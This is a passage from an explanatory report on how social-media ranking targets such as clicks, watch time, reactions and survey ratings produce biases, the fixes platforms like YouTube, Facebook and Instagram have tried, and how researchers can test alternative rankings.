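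These shares are weaker evidence than they look. In-group members wrote 60.1% of all the posts by people in the audit but only 50.5% of the first ten, even though News Feed ranked their posts higher. This is probably because the total behind the 50.5% includes posts by companies, which belong to neither group. Among posts by people alone, the paper's figures imply an in-group share of about 63% in the first ten places, compared with 60.1% overall. If the 59.9% also leaves out companies, users interacted with in-group posts no more often than expected from the mix of posts in their feeds. The 59.9% also comes from only 102 users, whose recent interactions may not have been with the posts they rated. None of this affects the gap of 1.19 slots.

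### Is haste the cause?

The audits are good evidence that News Feed favoured the in-group in 2020. They are much weaker evidence that haste was the reason, because the two Facebook systems differ in many other ways. News Feed ranks posts by people the user already knows, while the other system ranks strangers and acquaintances. They probably also learn from different data. The theory predicts a gap in News Feed and not in the other system, but many other theories would predict the same.

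The gap could instead reflect how close users are to the people posting. If users' closest friends tend to share their race, and News Feed favours people the user often interacts with, in-group posts will rank higher even if users make no snap judgements about race. Agan and colleagues partly tested this by asking 120 of the users how they knew each post's author. The gap was still 1.16 slots among posts by people outside the family, but this check doesn't separate close friends from distant ones.

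The audits also asked users different questions about the two systems. Users said how much they wanted to see each post, but for friend suggestions they said how familiar the person was, which is not the same as wanting to add them as a friend. The audits therefore found no in-group bias in People You May Know among equally familiar people, but it could still be biased among people the user would equally like to add.

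The American sample was unusual too. About two thirds of participants were women, about 40% were Asian, and the average age was 27. When Agan and colleagues reweighted the data to match the US population, the News Feed gap stayed at 1.19 slots. The estimate for People You May Know changed to an in-group advantage of 0.35 slots, with a standard error of 0.45. That is still consistent with no bias, but also with a bias as large as News Feed's.

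Users may have been polite in stating their preferences, since they gave their ratings aloud to an interviewer and someone who prefers posts by their own group may not want to show it. Agan and colleagues reply that they did not tell users the study was about race, and that none of the 50 they asked guessed it. They add that users would have had to keep a running tally over 60 posts to make their ratings come out even. These are reasonable answers, though people might rate every friend's post generously without keeping a tally. The paper also argues that politeness should have distorted the answers about friend suggestions in the same way, but this is less convincing because it is hardly rude to say that a person is unfamiliar.

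The users could rate only the posts they saw, so the audit would have missed any out-group posts that Facebook left out of the first 60. Data from 2020 also cannot show how Facebook ranks posts in 2026.

The film experiments avoid most of these problems because participants were randomly assigned to hurry or not. But the participants' choices had low stakes, and the evidence that haste had an effect comes mainly from the first experiment. Together, the studies make it plausible that haste adds to the bias in engagement data, but they do not show how much of News Feed's bias it explains.

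### Two ways to correct the ranking

Agan and colleagues propose two corrections that still use engagement data. In the first, the platform surveys a small sample of users about how much they want to see particular posts, then trains a second model to predict the gap between preference and behaviour from the posts' features. The platform adds the predicted gap to every post's ranking score.

In the example with u = 1, users want in-group and out-group posts equally but click on them at rates of 0.73 and 0.65 when in a hurry. The second model would learn that posts with the out-group's features are clicked at a rate 0.08 lower than they should be, and the platform would add 0.08 to their predictions. Nobody has to label the groups, because the ranking can disadvantage an out-group only if the features reveal the group, and the second model can then use the same features to correct the bias.

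The platform would first have to put survey ratings and clicks on the same scale, since a 5 out of 7 does not correspond to any particular click rate. If the survey is small, the model may turn a chance difference between groups into a lasting bonus or penalty, as in the second film experiment. The correction also depends on the quality of the survey answers. For political parties, it could even strengthen in-group bias, because Milli and colleagues found that stated preferences favoured users' own side more than engagement ranking did.

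The second correction compares behaviours that take different amounts of thought, so it does not need stated preferences. Agan and colleagues surveyed 576 adults in December 2022 about their habits on seven platforms, including TikTok, Netflix and Amazon. People reported thinking much more carefully about some behaviours than about others on the same platform. Ranking formulas do not seem to account for these differences. The paper cites a *New York Times* report that TikTok's formula added up predicted likes, comments and viewing time, although letting a video play takes much less thought than writing a comment.

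Suppose b is 0.4 for quick likes and 0.1 for more considered shares. For an out-group post with u = 1, the number inside the logistic function is then 0.6 for likes and 0.9 for shares. Reducing b by 0.3 raises that number by 0.3. The platform can therefore infer, without observing any unbiased behaviour, that removing the last 0.1 of bias should raise the number to 1.0, the same as for an in-group post.

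To do this, the platform needs to know the two values of b, or at least their ratio. Surveys can show that sharing takes more thought than liking, but not that it is a quarter as biased. If the platform wrongly believed that b was 0.2 for shares, it would extrapolate from 0.9 to 1.2. Out-group posts would then rank above in-group posts that users value just as much.

The method also assumes that both behaviours express the same preference, which is often false. Writing a reply takes more thought than tapping "like", but people also reply to posts they would rather not have seen, as in the earlier example of the insult. Moving from likes towards replies could therefore reduce one bias and increase another. Some behaviours are also much rarer than others in every group, so a platform would have to adjust for this before interpreting the difference between them.

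Neither correction appears to have been tested in published work, and the trial that Agan registered in 2025 repeats the film experiment without them. Both would be easier to test with a better measure of what people want on reflection. Ludwig and colleagues propose giving a small random sample of users more information and suggestions, then seeing who changes their mind. People who have already thought a choice through should be less likely to change it. A platform could run the same test on its survey answers before correcting a ranking to match them.

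## What happened when platforms changed their own targets?

Large platforms have replaced or reweighted their targets several times. Company statements and leaked documents suggest that a new target often reduced the distortion that had worried staff but introduced another.

### YouTube: clicks, minutes, ratings

When YouTube began building its recommender in 2008, it ranked videos by popularity. A person who mostly watched cooking videos would see the same sport and music as everyone else. Cristos Goodrow, who worked on the recommender for over a decade, described this system and its successors in a 2021 post for YouTube's blog.

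By early 2012, recommendations depended on clicks, so a video with a misleading thumbnail could do as well as a good one. Goodrow gives the example of a tennis fan who wants highlights of a Wimbledon match but keeps clicking on videos of people talking about it in their bedrooms. Measured by clicks, a fan who has to try five videos looks more satisfied than one who finds the highlights at once. Goodrow discussed with WNYC Studios how video makers known as "Reply Girls" exploited this system.

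In March 2012, YouTube's *Changes to Related and Recommended Videos* (2012) announced that time watched would become the leading signal from the following week, though clicks would still count. YouTube made a similar change to search later that year and reported "less clicking, more watching" in its tests. Goodrow says views dropped by 20% immediately. YouTube later told Business Insider that watch time had grown by 50% a year since the change. This growth doesn't show that viewers were better off, because YouTube was now trying to increase watch time.

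Goodrow admits to staying up late watching random videos instead of learning a language, like the impulsive user in Kleinberg and colleagues' model. To identify this kind of viewing, YouTube began asking some viewers to rate videos from one to five stars. It counts only time spent on videos rated four or five stars as "valued watchtime". Most viewers never answer, so a model trained on the answers predicts how everyone else would rate the videos.

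Ratings have errors too. Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024) report in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* that platform staff find it hard to get answers other than four or five on a five-point scale. If so, a threshold of four stars would let nearly everything through. The paper notes that one YouTube survey ran from "not good" to "absolutely outstanding", which spreads the answers out more. Goodrow notes that someone may also be very satisfied with a video claiming the Earth is flat. YouTube therefore uses classifiers trained on human evaluators' judgements to demote such videos, whatever their ratings.

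### Why minutes favour long videos

Watch time also favours long videos, a simpler flaw known as duration bias. Someone who watches 30% of a ten-minute video has spent three minutes on it, while someone who watches all of a one-minute video has spent one. A ranking by watch time puts the long video first, even though giving up after 30% suggests little enthusiasm. In 2012 YouTube told creators that it didn't matter whether their videos lasted a minute or an hour. But Goodrow told WNYC Studios that the system looked at the amount of time people spent and not just the percentage they watched, which gives longer videos an advantage.

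Engineers at Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video app, used more than 20 billion data points and found that watch time rose with video length (Zhan, Pei and colleagues, 2022, *Deconfounding Duration Bias in Watch-time Prediction for Video Recommendation*). Over 11 months, the videos the app showed shifted towards longer ones. The engineers attribute this partly to a feedback loop in which showing more long videos means more of the app's training data comes from them. One standard training method also weights each viewing in proportion to its length.

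Using the percentage watched would favour short videos instead. The one-minute video would score 100 and the ten-minute video 30, and creators would do best with clips of a few seconds. Zhan and colleagues instead compare each viewing with viewings of videos of similar length. Suppose that 60% of viewings of ten-minute videos last less than three minutes, and that 80% of viewings of one-minute videos stop before the end. The three-minute viewing is longer than 60% of its group and the one-minute viewing is longer than 80% of its group, so the short video did better.

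To apply this, Zhan and colleagues group videos by length, convert each watch time into a percentile within its group, and train one model to predict that percentile. They then convert the prediction back into seconds. In the example, the 60th percentile becomes three minutes and the 80th becomes one minute, so the long video still ranks first. The method improves the predictions, but the app continues to rank by expected minutes. In a 24-hour live test, it raised total watch time by 0.75% over predicting seconds directly, compared with a typical improvement of about 0.1%. They don't report whether the videos users saw got shorter.

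Liu, Han and colleagues (2025) at ByteDance, which developed TikTok, went further in *Relative Advantage Debiasing for Watch-Time Prediction in Short-Video Recommendation* and ranked by the percentile itself. They compare each viewing with other people's viewings of the same video, and with the same user's viewings of videos of similar length. The first comparison adjusts for everything fixed about a video, including its length and popularity. But it also removes the video's quality, because every video's average percentile is 50, however good the video is. The second comparison brings quality back in, since people watch more of a good video than of others the same length. The final score combines the two.

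### How popularity feeds on itself

A system can also favour one item over an equally good one because of early luck. Suppose 10% of people would click on either of two videos. In their first 100 showings each, video A gets 12 clicks and video B gets 8. A system that always picks the video with the higher click rate gives the next 1,000 showings to A, which gets about 100 more clicks. A's click rate falls to 10.2%, close to the true 10%, but B's stays at 8% because the system no longer shows it.

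Ranking by total clicks would now put A ahead by 112 to 8. Dividing by the number of showings makes the comparison fairer, but A still comes first. Only showing B to more people could reveal the mistake.

Popularity bias is the tendency of recommendation models to recommend popular items too often, which brings those items still more ratings. *The Unfairness of Multifactorial Bias in Recommendation* (Mansoury, Huang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates it with MovieLens, a standard collection of film ratings in which about 20% of the films have about 65% of the ratings. Models trained on such data mainly learn what popular items are like. High ratings are also concentrated on popular items, which adds to their advantage.

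Mansoury and colleagues replace each rating with its percentile among the ratings of the same item. A five-star rating for a film then counts for less if nearly everyone gives that film five stars. In tests with six algorithms and four datasets, this spread recommendations more evenly with almost no loss of accuracy. But they measured accuracy on existing ratings, which already favour popular items, so a live test could give different results.

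### Measuring the same target more fairly

Popular posts are often popular because they are good, so a platform may not want to remove popularity's effect entirely. *Baseline and Incremental* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how Instagram handles this. Its feed, like X's, uses a weighted sum of predicted actions. Many of these predictions largely reflect habit. Predicted likes, for example, have a rank correlation of 0.69 with how often the viewer has liked posts in the past.

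Instagram keeps the original prediction and adds a second term with its own weight. The new term compares the prediction with a baseline, which can be the viewer's usual rate, the post's rate among all viewers, or the other candidates for the same feed. For sharing a post outside the app, the term is

Δ = p · logistic(logit(p) − logit(b))

where p is the predicted probability of a share, b is the viewer's usual rate of sharing, and logit(x) = ln(x/(1 − x)). If p is 2% and the viewer usually shares 1% of posts, Δ is 0.013. If the viewer usually shares 4%, it is 0.007. The same prediction adds about twice as much to the score for the person who rarely shares.

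To reduce duration bias, Instagram trains a model to predict whether a viewer will spend longer on a video than three quarters of viewers spend on videos of similar length. This prediction has almost no correlation with video length (−0.02), compared with +0.22 for the ordinary prediction of time spent. Instagram also added a term that compares the predicted time on a post with the post's average. This increased views outside the video player by 2.2%, as photos and shorter posts ranked higher.

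Chen and colleagues tested six such terms. For each one, they randomly assigned users to a feed with the original prediction, the comparison term, both or neither. Using both did better than using either alone in 11 of 13 comparisons, though both differences were statistically significant in only 7. Using both for outside shares raised those shares by 59% relative to using neither, but raised visits by only 0.09%. Part of the gain may come from the extra weight on the signal, since the team did not retune the single-term versions.

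These corrections all measure engagement more fairly, but they keep it as the target. If a video insulting a political party holds people longer than other videos of its length, it will still rank high after a correction for duration, and only a change of target would move it down. A new target can also have some of the same measurement problems, as star ratings do with popularity bias.

One of the six Instagram terms comes close to a change of target. It predicts whether a viewer will tap "See more" on a recommended post to ask for more like it. When Instagram launched it, a measure of interest in recommended posts rose by 0.63%, while time spent in the feed fell by 0.12%.

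### Facebook's points for conversation

Facebook made a much larger change of target in January 2018. In *Bringing People Closer Together*, Mosseri (2018) announced that News Feed would favour posts that led to conversations, and would put friends and family ahead of publishers. Mark Zuckerberg said he expected people to spend less time on Facebook but find that time more valuable. In *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, a *Wall Street Journal* report on leaked documents, Hagey and Horwitz (2021) found a second motive. Comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, and staff feared that people would eventually stop using the site.

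Facebook called its new measure "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. A like was worth 1 point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text 5, and a significant comment or reshare 30, with multipliers for how close the two people were. Facebook had some evidence for treating interactions differently. According to KEYT, Facebook had asked over 69,000 people in five countries what feedback they found meaningful. Respondents cared more about who they interacted with than about the type of interaction.

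These points, like X's reply weight in the earlier example, could put a hostile post first. Suppose a friend's photo gets 100 likes and one significant comment, for 130 points. An article attacking a political party gets 20 likes, 10 angry reactions and four significant comments, for 20 + 50 + 120 = 190 points. The article ranks above the photo even if all four comments are insults.

Jonah Peretti, the head of the publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook about a similar problem later that year. One divisive BuzzFeed post about white people had received 16,000 comments, many of them from people criticising BuzzFeed or arguing about race, while its articles on self-care and animals did poorly. BuzzFeed had an interest in complaining because it had lost traffic, but Facebook's own researchers also found that misinformation and toxic or violent content were "inordinately prevalent among reshares".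 One Polish party's social media team estimated that it had increased the share of its posts that were negative from half to 80% because of the new ranking.

The documents contain mixed evidence on whether users were worse off. In tests in August 2018, time spent fell, the decline in comments slowed and the number of daily users mostly improved. Many people surveyed that summer said their feeds had got worse. But Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2018 experiment in which the new ranking increased the number of people reporting the highest satisfaction by 0.5%. Another comparison, with 100,000 people, found no difference in well-being, which the change was supposed to improve. Such experiments would not detect any harm from publishers and parties becoming more negative, because users with the old ranking read the same publishers.

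The best-known part of this history is the weight given to the angry reaction. Merrill and Oremus (2021) traced it through the leaked documents in *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'*, written for the *Washington Post*. The weights below are multiples of the weight given to a like.

| Date | Angry | Love and sad |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 5 | 5 |
| 2018 | 4 | 4 |
| 2020 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| September 2020 | 0 | 2 |

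The weight of 5 predates the 2018 overhaul and applied to every emoji reaction. Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* criticised the *Post*'s headline for suggesting that Facebook had singled out anger. Facebook reasoned that choosing an emoji takes slightly more effort than tapping "like" and so shows a stronger response. But Zuckerberg once publicly encouraged a user to express dislike with the angry reaction, which would have brought more posts of the same kind.

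In 2019, Facebook's data scientists found that angry reactions were much more frequent on misinformation and toxic posts. Proposals to reduce the weight of angry reactions failed that year, partly because managers were reluctant to value some emotions above others. When Facebook later cut the weight to zero, users saw less misinformation and less disturbing content, and their activity did not change.

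The cut may have had no downside because angry reactions were so rare. People used them 429 million times a week, compared with 63 billion likes and 11 billion "love" reactions. Even at five points each, angry reactions would have made up under 2% of the three reactions' combined points. They would have mattered mainly for the few posts that attracted a lot of anger, like the quarrels in the earlier example of rare but very large errors.

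Facebook found it harder to cut more common signals, such as the boost for posts that people were likely to comment on or share further down a chain of reshares. It removed this boost for political and health posts in spring 2020, after tests showed that doing so reduced false content. According to an internal memo from that April, Zuckerberg would not extend the change if there was "a material tradeoff with MSI impact", MSI being the measure Facebook had introduced as a proxy for worthwhile contact. In 2021, Facebook stopped promoting political posts on the basis of predicted comments and shares.

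### Short tests and long-run retention

Managers might accept a change that lowers engagement if it keeps more users in the long run. Cunningham and colleagues collected evidence on this at a workshop with 18 participants, including staff from seven major platforms. The participants agreed that ranking by predicted engagement retains users much better than a chronological feed, but thought adding other signals could improve retention further.

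The clearest public evidence comes from experiments that ran for months or years. Facebook switched off some of its quality rules, including those against clickbait, for a random group of users. After a month, these users were seeing about 0.4% more posts. After two years, they were less active than other users. When YouTube demoted tabloid-style videos, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but by three months it was higher than it would have been without the change. Platforms typically run launch tests for only one to two weeks, so they would probably have seen the early drop in engagement from such quality rules and missed the later gain.

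Five of the seven platforms were already predicting users' answers to survey questions about single posts, such as whether a post was worth their time. On one platform, the predictions had a typical correlation of about 0.2 with the real answers, explaining only about 4% of the variation. Even so, when Facebook used "worth your time" predictions to rank political posts in a 15-day test in 2020, views of misinformation fell by 12%. Several platforms said that at least one of their survey models correlated with long-term retention, but Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence for this.

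Companies also have some control over survey results because they choose the questions. Former Facebook employees have claimed that the company chose "Is this post good for the world?" because the answers matched its existing measures of misinformation. Even so, users rated the 1% to 2% of posts with the highest reach as bad for the world more often, and good for the world less often, than posts in general. This is what one would expect if the errors in engagement are largest at the top of the ranking.

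Most of this evidence comes from people who have worked at platforms, and much of it is unpublished. Retention is a proxy as well, since people also return out of habit.

### What the platforms optimise in 2026

"Optimise" can refer to the weights in the ranking formula, the results that decide whether a change launches, or the goals of the whole company. Instagram uses software to tune the weights on predicted engagement to improve a few main metrics. Chen and colleagues call sessions and daily active users the core measures of visits and retention. Most of the terms they studied could launch only if they improved sessions or time spent. X also ranks by predicted engagement.

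Chinese platforms describe similar systems. In *Rethinking Multi-objective Ranking Ensemble in Recommender System* (2026), Xia, Sun and colleagues combine predicted purchases, comments, follows, long views and likes into one score for live shopping on Kuaishou. Liu and colleagues at ByteDance call watch time the standard proxy for interest in short videos, and judge live tests by watch time and how often people finish or skip a video.

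According to YouTube's undated guide to its recommendations, the system considers whether viewers choose a video, how long they watch it, and whether they enjoy it, as measured by likes and surveys. YouTube has therefore kept clicks and watch time alongside ratings, and it still demotes borderline content separately.

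## How can one test whether a different target reduces a bias?

Facebook's 2018 overhaul of its News Feed changed several things at once, so comparing feeds from before and after can't show the effect of the new target alone. A test needs two sets of feeds from the same period that differ only in their target.

### The steps of a test

Suppose a platform wants to know whether ranking by predicted survey answers, instead of predicted engagement, reduces in-group bias. It first has to define the bias and the standard of comparison. For example, it could measure how many places higher in-group posts rank than out-group posts that the user wants to see just as much.

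The researchers should fix this measure before they see any results, usually by publicly registering a plan. Even if a new target has no effect, a test with ten independent outcomes has a 40% chance of producing at least one result that is significant at the 5% level. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, registered ten primary outcomes for a six-month test of five alternative rankings on Facebook, X and Reddit. They also reported their departures from the plan. For example, a software fault made their counts of viewed posts on Facebook unreliable, so they reported total engagement instead of engagement per post.

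A test should change only the target, which takes some care. A new ranking takes time to compute, and a slow feed may put people off regardless of its content. Stray and colleagues therefore sent the control group's feeds through the same server and returned every feed after half a second. The pool of posts should also stay the same, but three of their five rankings added posts from elsewhere, so those comparisons measure the combined effect of the new target and the new posts.

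The next step is to check that the feed changed. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) moved hostile political posts down in some people's X feeds and up in others'. Exposure to such posts fell by 91.2% in the first group but rose by only 23.1% in the second. Without this check, a finding of no effect could mean that people saw much the same posts as before.

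A change in the feed can be a result or just a check that the intervention worked, depending on the claim. In *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election*, Brady planned to count the hostile posts in a feed designed to contain fewer of them. A referee objected that this only tested whether the design worked. The objection is fair if the claim is about users' attitudes. But in-group bias is a property of the ranking, so the order of the posts is the result, as long as researchers measure it with something other than the quantity the new target maximises.

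The test should also measure likely side effects, such as changes in satisfaction or time spent, and whether bias has moved elsewhere. In the earlier example of Nadia's feed, balancing the two parties would still leave her with the rudest posts from the other side. A new target might also balance the parties by relying on a few prolific authors.

### Studying a ranking without changing it

Agan and colleagues audited Facebook by comparing the ranks of posts that users said they wanted to see equally. This design can show that a ranking favours one group relative to users' stated preferences, but not why it does so or whether another target would do better.

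Another kind of audit holds the text constant. Wang and Singhal (2026), in *Whose Posts Get Ranked*, collected the top 50 posts from 1,366 public feeds on Bluesky, a social network that lets outsiders build their own feeds, and looked for posts of similar age with identical text but different authors. In 33% of the matched sets, one copy made the top 50 and another didn't. Authors who were new to a feed did worse, losing 74% of head-to-head comparisons even when they had more followers than the other author. Differences in wording can't explain this gap, but other differences between the authors might. The audit also has no data on what readers wanted to see, so it can't show whether they lose anything by it.

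Offline re-ranking goes further. Researchers collect posts along with users' ratings, then work out which posts another target would have put first. Milli and colleagues did this with stated preferences. The method takes few resources, and researchers can try many targets on the same posts. It shows how the feed's content would change, but not how people would respond to it. Past likes are a poor guide to those responses because they depend on where a post appeared. *Paper Skygest* (2026), which describes a Bluesky feed of academic papers, reports strong effects of position on likes and reposts. A post that got a like in first place might not have got it in twentieth. The collection may also lack posts that a new target would favour, if the old ranking never showed them to anyone.

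### Changing the feed

A browser extension can re-rank a live feed. It intercepts posts before they appear, sends them to the researchers' server for scoring, and displays them in the new order. Participants keep their own accounts and friends. Because they are randomly assigned to groups, later differences between the groups are due to the re-ranking or to chance. Stanford University (2025) noted that Piccardi and colleagues did this without X's direct cooperation.

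However, the extension receives only the few dozen posts that the platform has already picked, so researchers can test a new target only on posts chosen for the old one. Piccardi and colleagues could easily move hostile posts down, but to add more, they had to use posts from other participants' feeds.

Custom feeds on Bluesky avoid this limit, because researchers can choose from all public posts and know the exact rule behind every feed. Brady used them to compare three rankings over eight weeks around the 2024 US election, according to Northwestern University (2026). Brady's team wrote the engagement ranking themselves, so the results may not carry over to the rankings of X or Facebook. Brady originally planned to pay newcomers to join Bluesky, but recruited existing users after referees pointed out that newcomers would have no friends there and could log in, like the first post and leave.

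Only a platform can change the whole system, including the choice of candidates and the feed on people's phones, and test it on millions of users. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) collected the experience of 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities. Platforms with over 10 million monthly users run at least 10,000 experiments a year, most of them short. Some platforms also keep a random group of users, known as a holdout, on the old system for months or years, which is the best way to measure slow effects. But platforms often make other changes to the new version during the test, so the final difference reflects all the changes combined.

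A laboratory platform is a small site that researchers build themselves, where they can give each community a different ranking rule. They can observe how some participants' ratings change what others see, which a test on scattered individuals can't show. The University of Copenhagen's *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users* describes an experiment by Jason Burton and colleagues on how such rules affect people's beliefs. However, participants usually have no friends or reputation on the site, and the posts are less varied than on a real network.

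The cheapest test uses language models in place of people. Li, Wertz and colleagues (2026), in *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms*, gave 13,835 simulated users an age, a gender and a level of education, and showed them feeds of 40 real posts. Some feeds contained extra news, and others also moved it to the top. To check the simulation, the team compared the results for the extra-news feeds with those of an experiment on human YouTube users. Each percentage point of news added to the feed raised the news share of engagement by 1.1 to 1.3 points in the simulation, while in the experiment it raised the news share of videos watched by 1.4 points.

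This agreement doesn't extend to moving news to the top, which had by far the largest effect. In the unmodified feeds, 70% of the simulated users' engagement went to the first three posts. People also favour the top of a feed, but they scroll. The model receives all 40 posts as one long text, and models tend to respond to the position of items in such texts. The team also excluded simulated users who never acted, which left the control group about 400 smaller than each of the others, so the groups may no longer be fully comparable.

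Simulations can also depend on details that should not matter. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, had language models play a game in which two players choose whether to cooperate. Presenting the same description of a player in a different format changed one model's cooperation rate by 76 percentage points and another's by 1. Münker, Schwager and Rettinger (2025), in *Don't Trust Generative Agents to Mimic Communication on Social Networks*, argue that researchers should check simulated users against real ones in the same setting. Until someone has made that check for a given change of target, a simulation is more useful for choosing which rankings to test on people than for predicting the result.

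### How many people does a test need?

In a test with n people in each of two arms, the difference between the arms has a standard error of √(2/n) standard deviations. To be significant at the 5% level, an estimate must be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. For 80% of estimates to clear that threshold, the true effect has to lie another 0.84 standard errors beyond it. If d is the true effect in standard deviations, this gives

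n per arm = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² / d² = 15.7 / d²

*Power Tools for Epidemiologists* derives the same formula. Lehr (1992), in *Sixteen S-Squared Over D-Squared*, rounded 15.7 up to 16 to make it easier to remember.

Detecting an effect of 0.24, the size Milli and colleagues found for the partisanship of posts, requires about 270 people per arm. Effects on attitudes are usually much smaller, and detecting an effect of 0.03 requires about 17,400 per arm. Brady first planned on about 530 people per arm, enough to reliably detect an effect of 0.17 in a single survey. A referee replied that one of the larger effects in the literature was 0.03 to 0.06, from a study of 17,635 people. Brady then replaced hostility between parties as a main outcome with perceptions of polarisation. Another referee had reservations, because such perceptions are easier to shift but arguably matter less.

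Surveying the same people several times reduces the number of participants a test needs. *Beyond baseline and follow-up* (McKenzie, 2012) shows that repeated measurements average out noise, which helps most when a person's answers vary a lot from one survey to the next. A survey before the test also helps, because researchers can then remove initial differences between people. They can subtract each person's earlier answer from the later one, or include the earlier answer as a control in a regression. A World Bank blog post recommends the regression when answers are weakly correlated over time.

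The table gives the number of people needed per arm to detect an effect of 0.03, if any two of a person's answers have the correlation shown.

| Surveys and analysis | Correlation 0.8 | Correlation 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| One survey after the test | 17,400 | 17,400 |
| One before and one after, subtracted | 7,000 | 24,400 |
| One before and one after, regression | 6,300 | 15,800 |
| One before and four after, regression | 3,700 | 6,700 |

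When earlier and later answers have a correlation of 0.3, subtracting the earlier answer adds more noise than it removes, so it is better to ignore it. Piccardi and colleagues extended repeated measurement by placing short surveys in the feed. Each participant answered about 13 questions on their feelings towards the other party.

Combining several new rankings into one treatment group also reduces the number of participants needed. Stray and colleagues assigned one seventh of participants to each of five rankings and two sevenths to the control group. With a single survey and no baseline, this design would need about 91,500 people to detect an effect of 0.03 from one ranking, but only 42,700 to detect the same average effect across all five. But if one ranking reduced polarisation by 0.10 and the others did nothing, the average would be 0.02, and researchers couldn't tell from it which ranking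 had worked.

Their sample was still small for effects of this size. Of 9,386 participants, 5,700 answered the survey before the election and 3,739 the final one. Even with the baseline survey, reliably detecting an average effect of 0.03 would require a correlation above about 0.9 between people's earlier and later answers. Tests with too few people can still produce significant results, but the estimates then tend to be too large, because smaller ones would not have been significant.

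### Can a quick measure stand in for a slow one?

Some effects take too long to measure in every test, so platforms judge most changes by a short-run proxy. They can check a proxy against past experiments that measured both the proxy and the long-run outcome. If changes that raised the proxy also tended to raise the outcome, the proxy is useful for judging new changes. A surrogate index combines several short-run measures into one prediction of the long-run outcome.

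Tripuraneni, Richardson and colleagues (2023), in *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments*, define the quality of a proxy as

quality = r / √(1 + noise/signal)

where r is the correlation, across experiments, between the true effects on the proxy and on the outcome. The signal is the variance of the true effects on the proxy, and the noise is the variance of the sampling error in measuring them.

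The best proxy therefore depends on the size of the test. Suppose return visits have an r of 0.8 but 15 times as much noise as signal, while likes have an r of 0.4 and equal noise and signal. Likes are then the better proxy, with a quality of 0.28 against 0.20 for return visits. With 20 times as many users, the noise in both falls to a twentieth, and return visits are better, at 0.60 against 0.39 for likes.

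Tripuraneni and colleagues applied this to 307 past tests of a recommender. Their best combination of three measures had a quality of 0.30. Their formula implies that such a proxy moves in the same direction as the long-run outcome in only about 60% of tests, if effects follow a bell curve centred on zero. Platforms do better in practice because they act mainly on the clearest results.

Past experiments can also make a proxy look better than it is. If one arm happens to get more of the keenest users, it will have more clicks and more return visits, even if the change being tested did nothing. Sigerson and colleagues explain that randomly shuffling users between arms, which removes any true effect, still produces a strong relationship between the two measures. One remedy is to split each experiment in half at random, then estimate the effect on the proxy from one half and on the outcome from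 the other.

Many platforms have run too few long experiments to fit a surrogate index to them, so they fit it to ordinary usage data. People with more free time click more today and visit more next year, so such an index can overstate the value of extra clicks. In a 21-month experiment on the music service Pandora, methods based on ordinary data sometimes got the direction of the long-run effect wrong. A surrogate index also assumes that the change being tested affects the long-run outcome only through the measures in the index. *Estimating Effects of Long-Term Treatments* (2023) describes this assumption as untestable in practice.

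When that assumption fails, a change can improve the proxy but harm the outcome. Statisticians call this the surrogate paradox. Suppose that in past experiments each 1% rise in clicks brought a 0.1% rise in retention. A new ranking that favours misleading headlines raises clicks by 2%, so the platform expects retention to rise by 0.2%. But the headlines also disappoint people, which lowers retention by 0.5%, so retention falls by 0.3% overall. Something similar happened when Bing deliberately made its search results worse. People put more effort into refining their queries, then gradually came back less often.

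The experts in Sigerson and colleagues' workshop thought such reversals were rare. At Netflix, launch decisions after two weeks would have matched those after two months in 95% of 200 tests. But the experts named changes to content-quality signals as an exception, and replacing engagement with a measure of quality is such a change. These proxies also predict outcomes such as retention. Validating a proxy for polarisation or in-group bias would take many long experiments that measured those outcomes, and few exist.

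### What can still go wrong

Researchers now often use a language model to choose which posts a new ranking should demote, and they may use the same model to score the resulting feed. Piccardi and colleagues did this when they measured exposure to hostile posts, so the 91.2% drop shows that the re-ranking worked as programmed, but not how much hostility the model missed. Their main results are less vulnerable to this problem because they come from surveys of the participants.

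*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) warns that even a labeller with 95% accuracy can bias a result if its errors are related to what the study compares. Suppose a model with that accuracy labels an old and a new feed, each with 10 hostile posts out of 100. In the old feed, it wrongly flags five harmless posts and reports 15 hostile ones. In the new feed, it misses five hostile posts and reports only five. Hostility appears to have fallen by two thirds, although it hasn't changed. This pattern is likely if the new feed is ranked using the same model's scores, because the ranking promotes the hostile posts that the model fails to recognise.

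*"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026) found that a model's overall agreement with human labels doesn't reveal such errors. It recommends having people label a sample from each part of the comparison, here both feeds. Reading the posts can also help. Stray and colleagues removed a classifier for nuance after finding that it mostly measured comment length.

Extensions also usually work only on computers, while most social media use is on phones. Stray and colleagues recruited people who did at least 30% of their social media use on a desktop, but their phone feeds did not change. Changing every feed would probably have a larger effect, but dividing the result by the desktop share would be a guess, since the effect may not be proportional to the share of feeds changed. Piccardi and colleagues asked participants to use X only in a browser, which strengthens the treatment but makes their use less typical.

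The volunteers are not typical either. In Stray and colleagues' sample, 62% were Democrats or leaned Democratic. People who agree to install an extension may also be more open to a different feed, or more aware of being observed. In Piccardi and colleagues' study, 74% said they noticed no effect on their experience of X, so few are likely to have guessed the purpose and adjusted their answers to suit it.

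Drop-out can undo the benefits of random assignment. Of the 17,095 people who installed Stray and colleagues' extension, 9,386 kept it for at least a week and answered a survey. The losses were similar in every arm, but different kinds of people could still have left each one. Brady's study lost more people from the chronological feed than from the other two. Referees asked for checks, and one referee suggested Lee bounds. If 60% of the treatment group and 50% of the control group answer the last survey, researchers estimate the effect twice, once without the most favourable sixth of the treatment group's answers and once without the least favourable sixth. Apart from sampling error, the true effect for people who would have answered in either group lies between the two estimates, as long as the treatment didn't make anyone less likely to answer.

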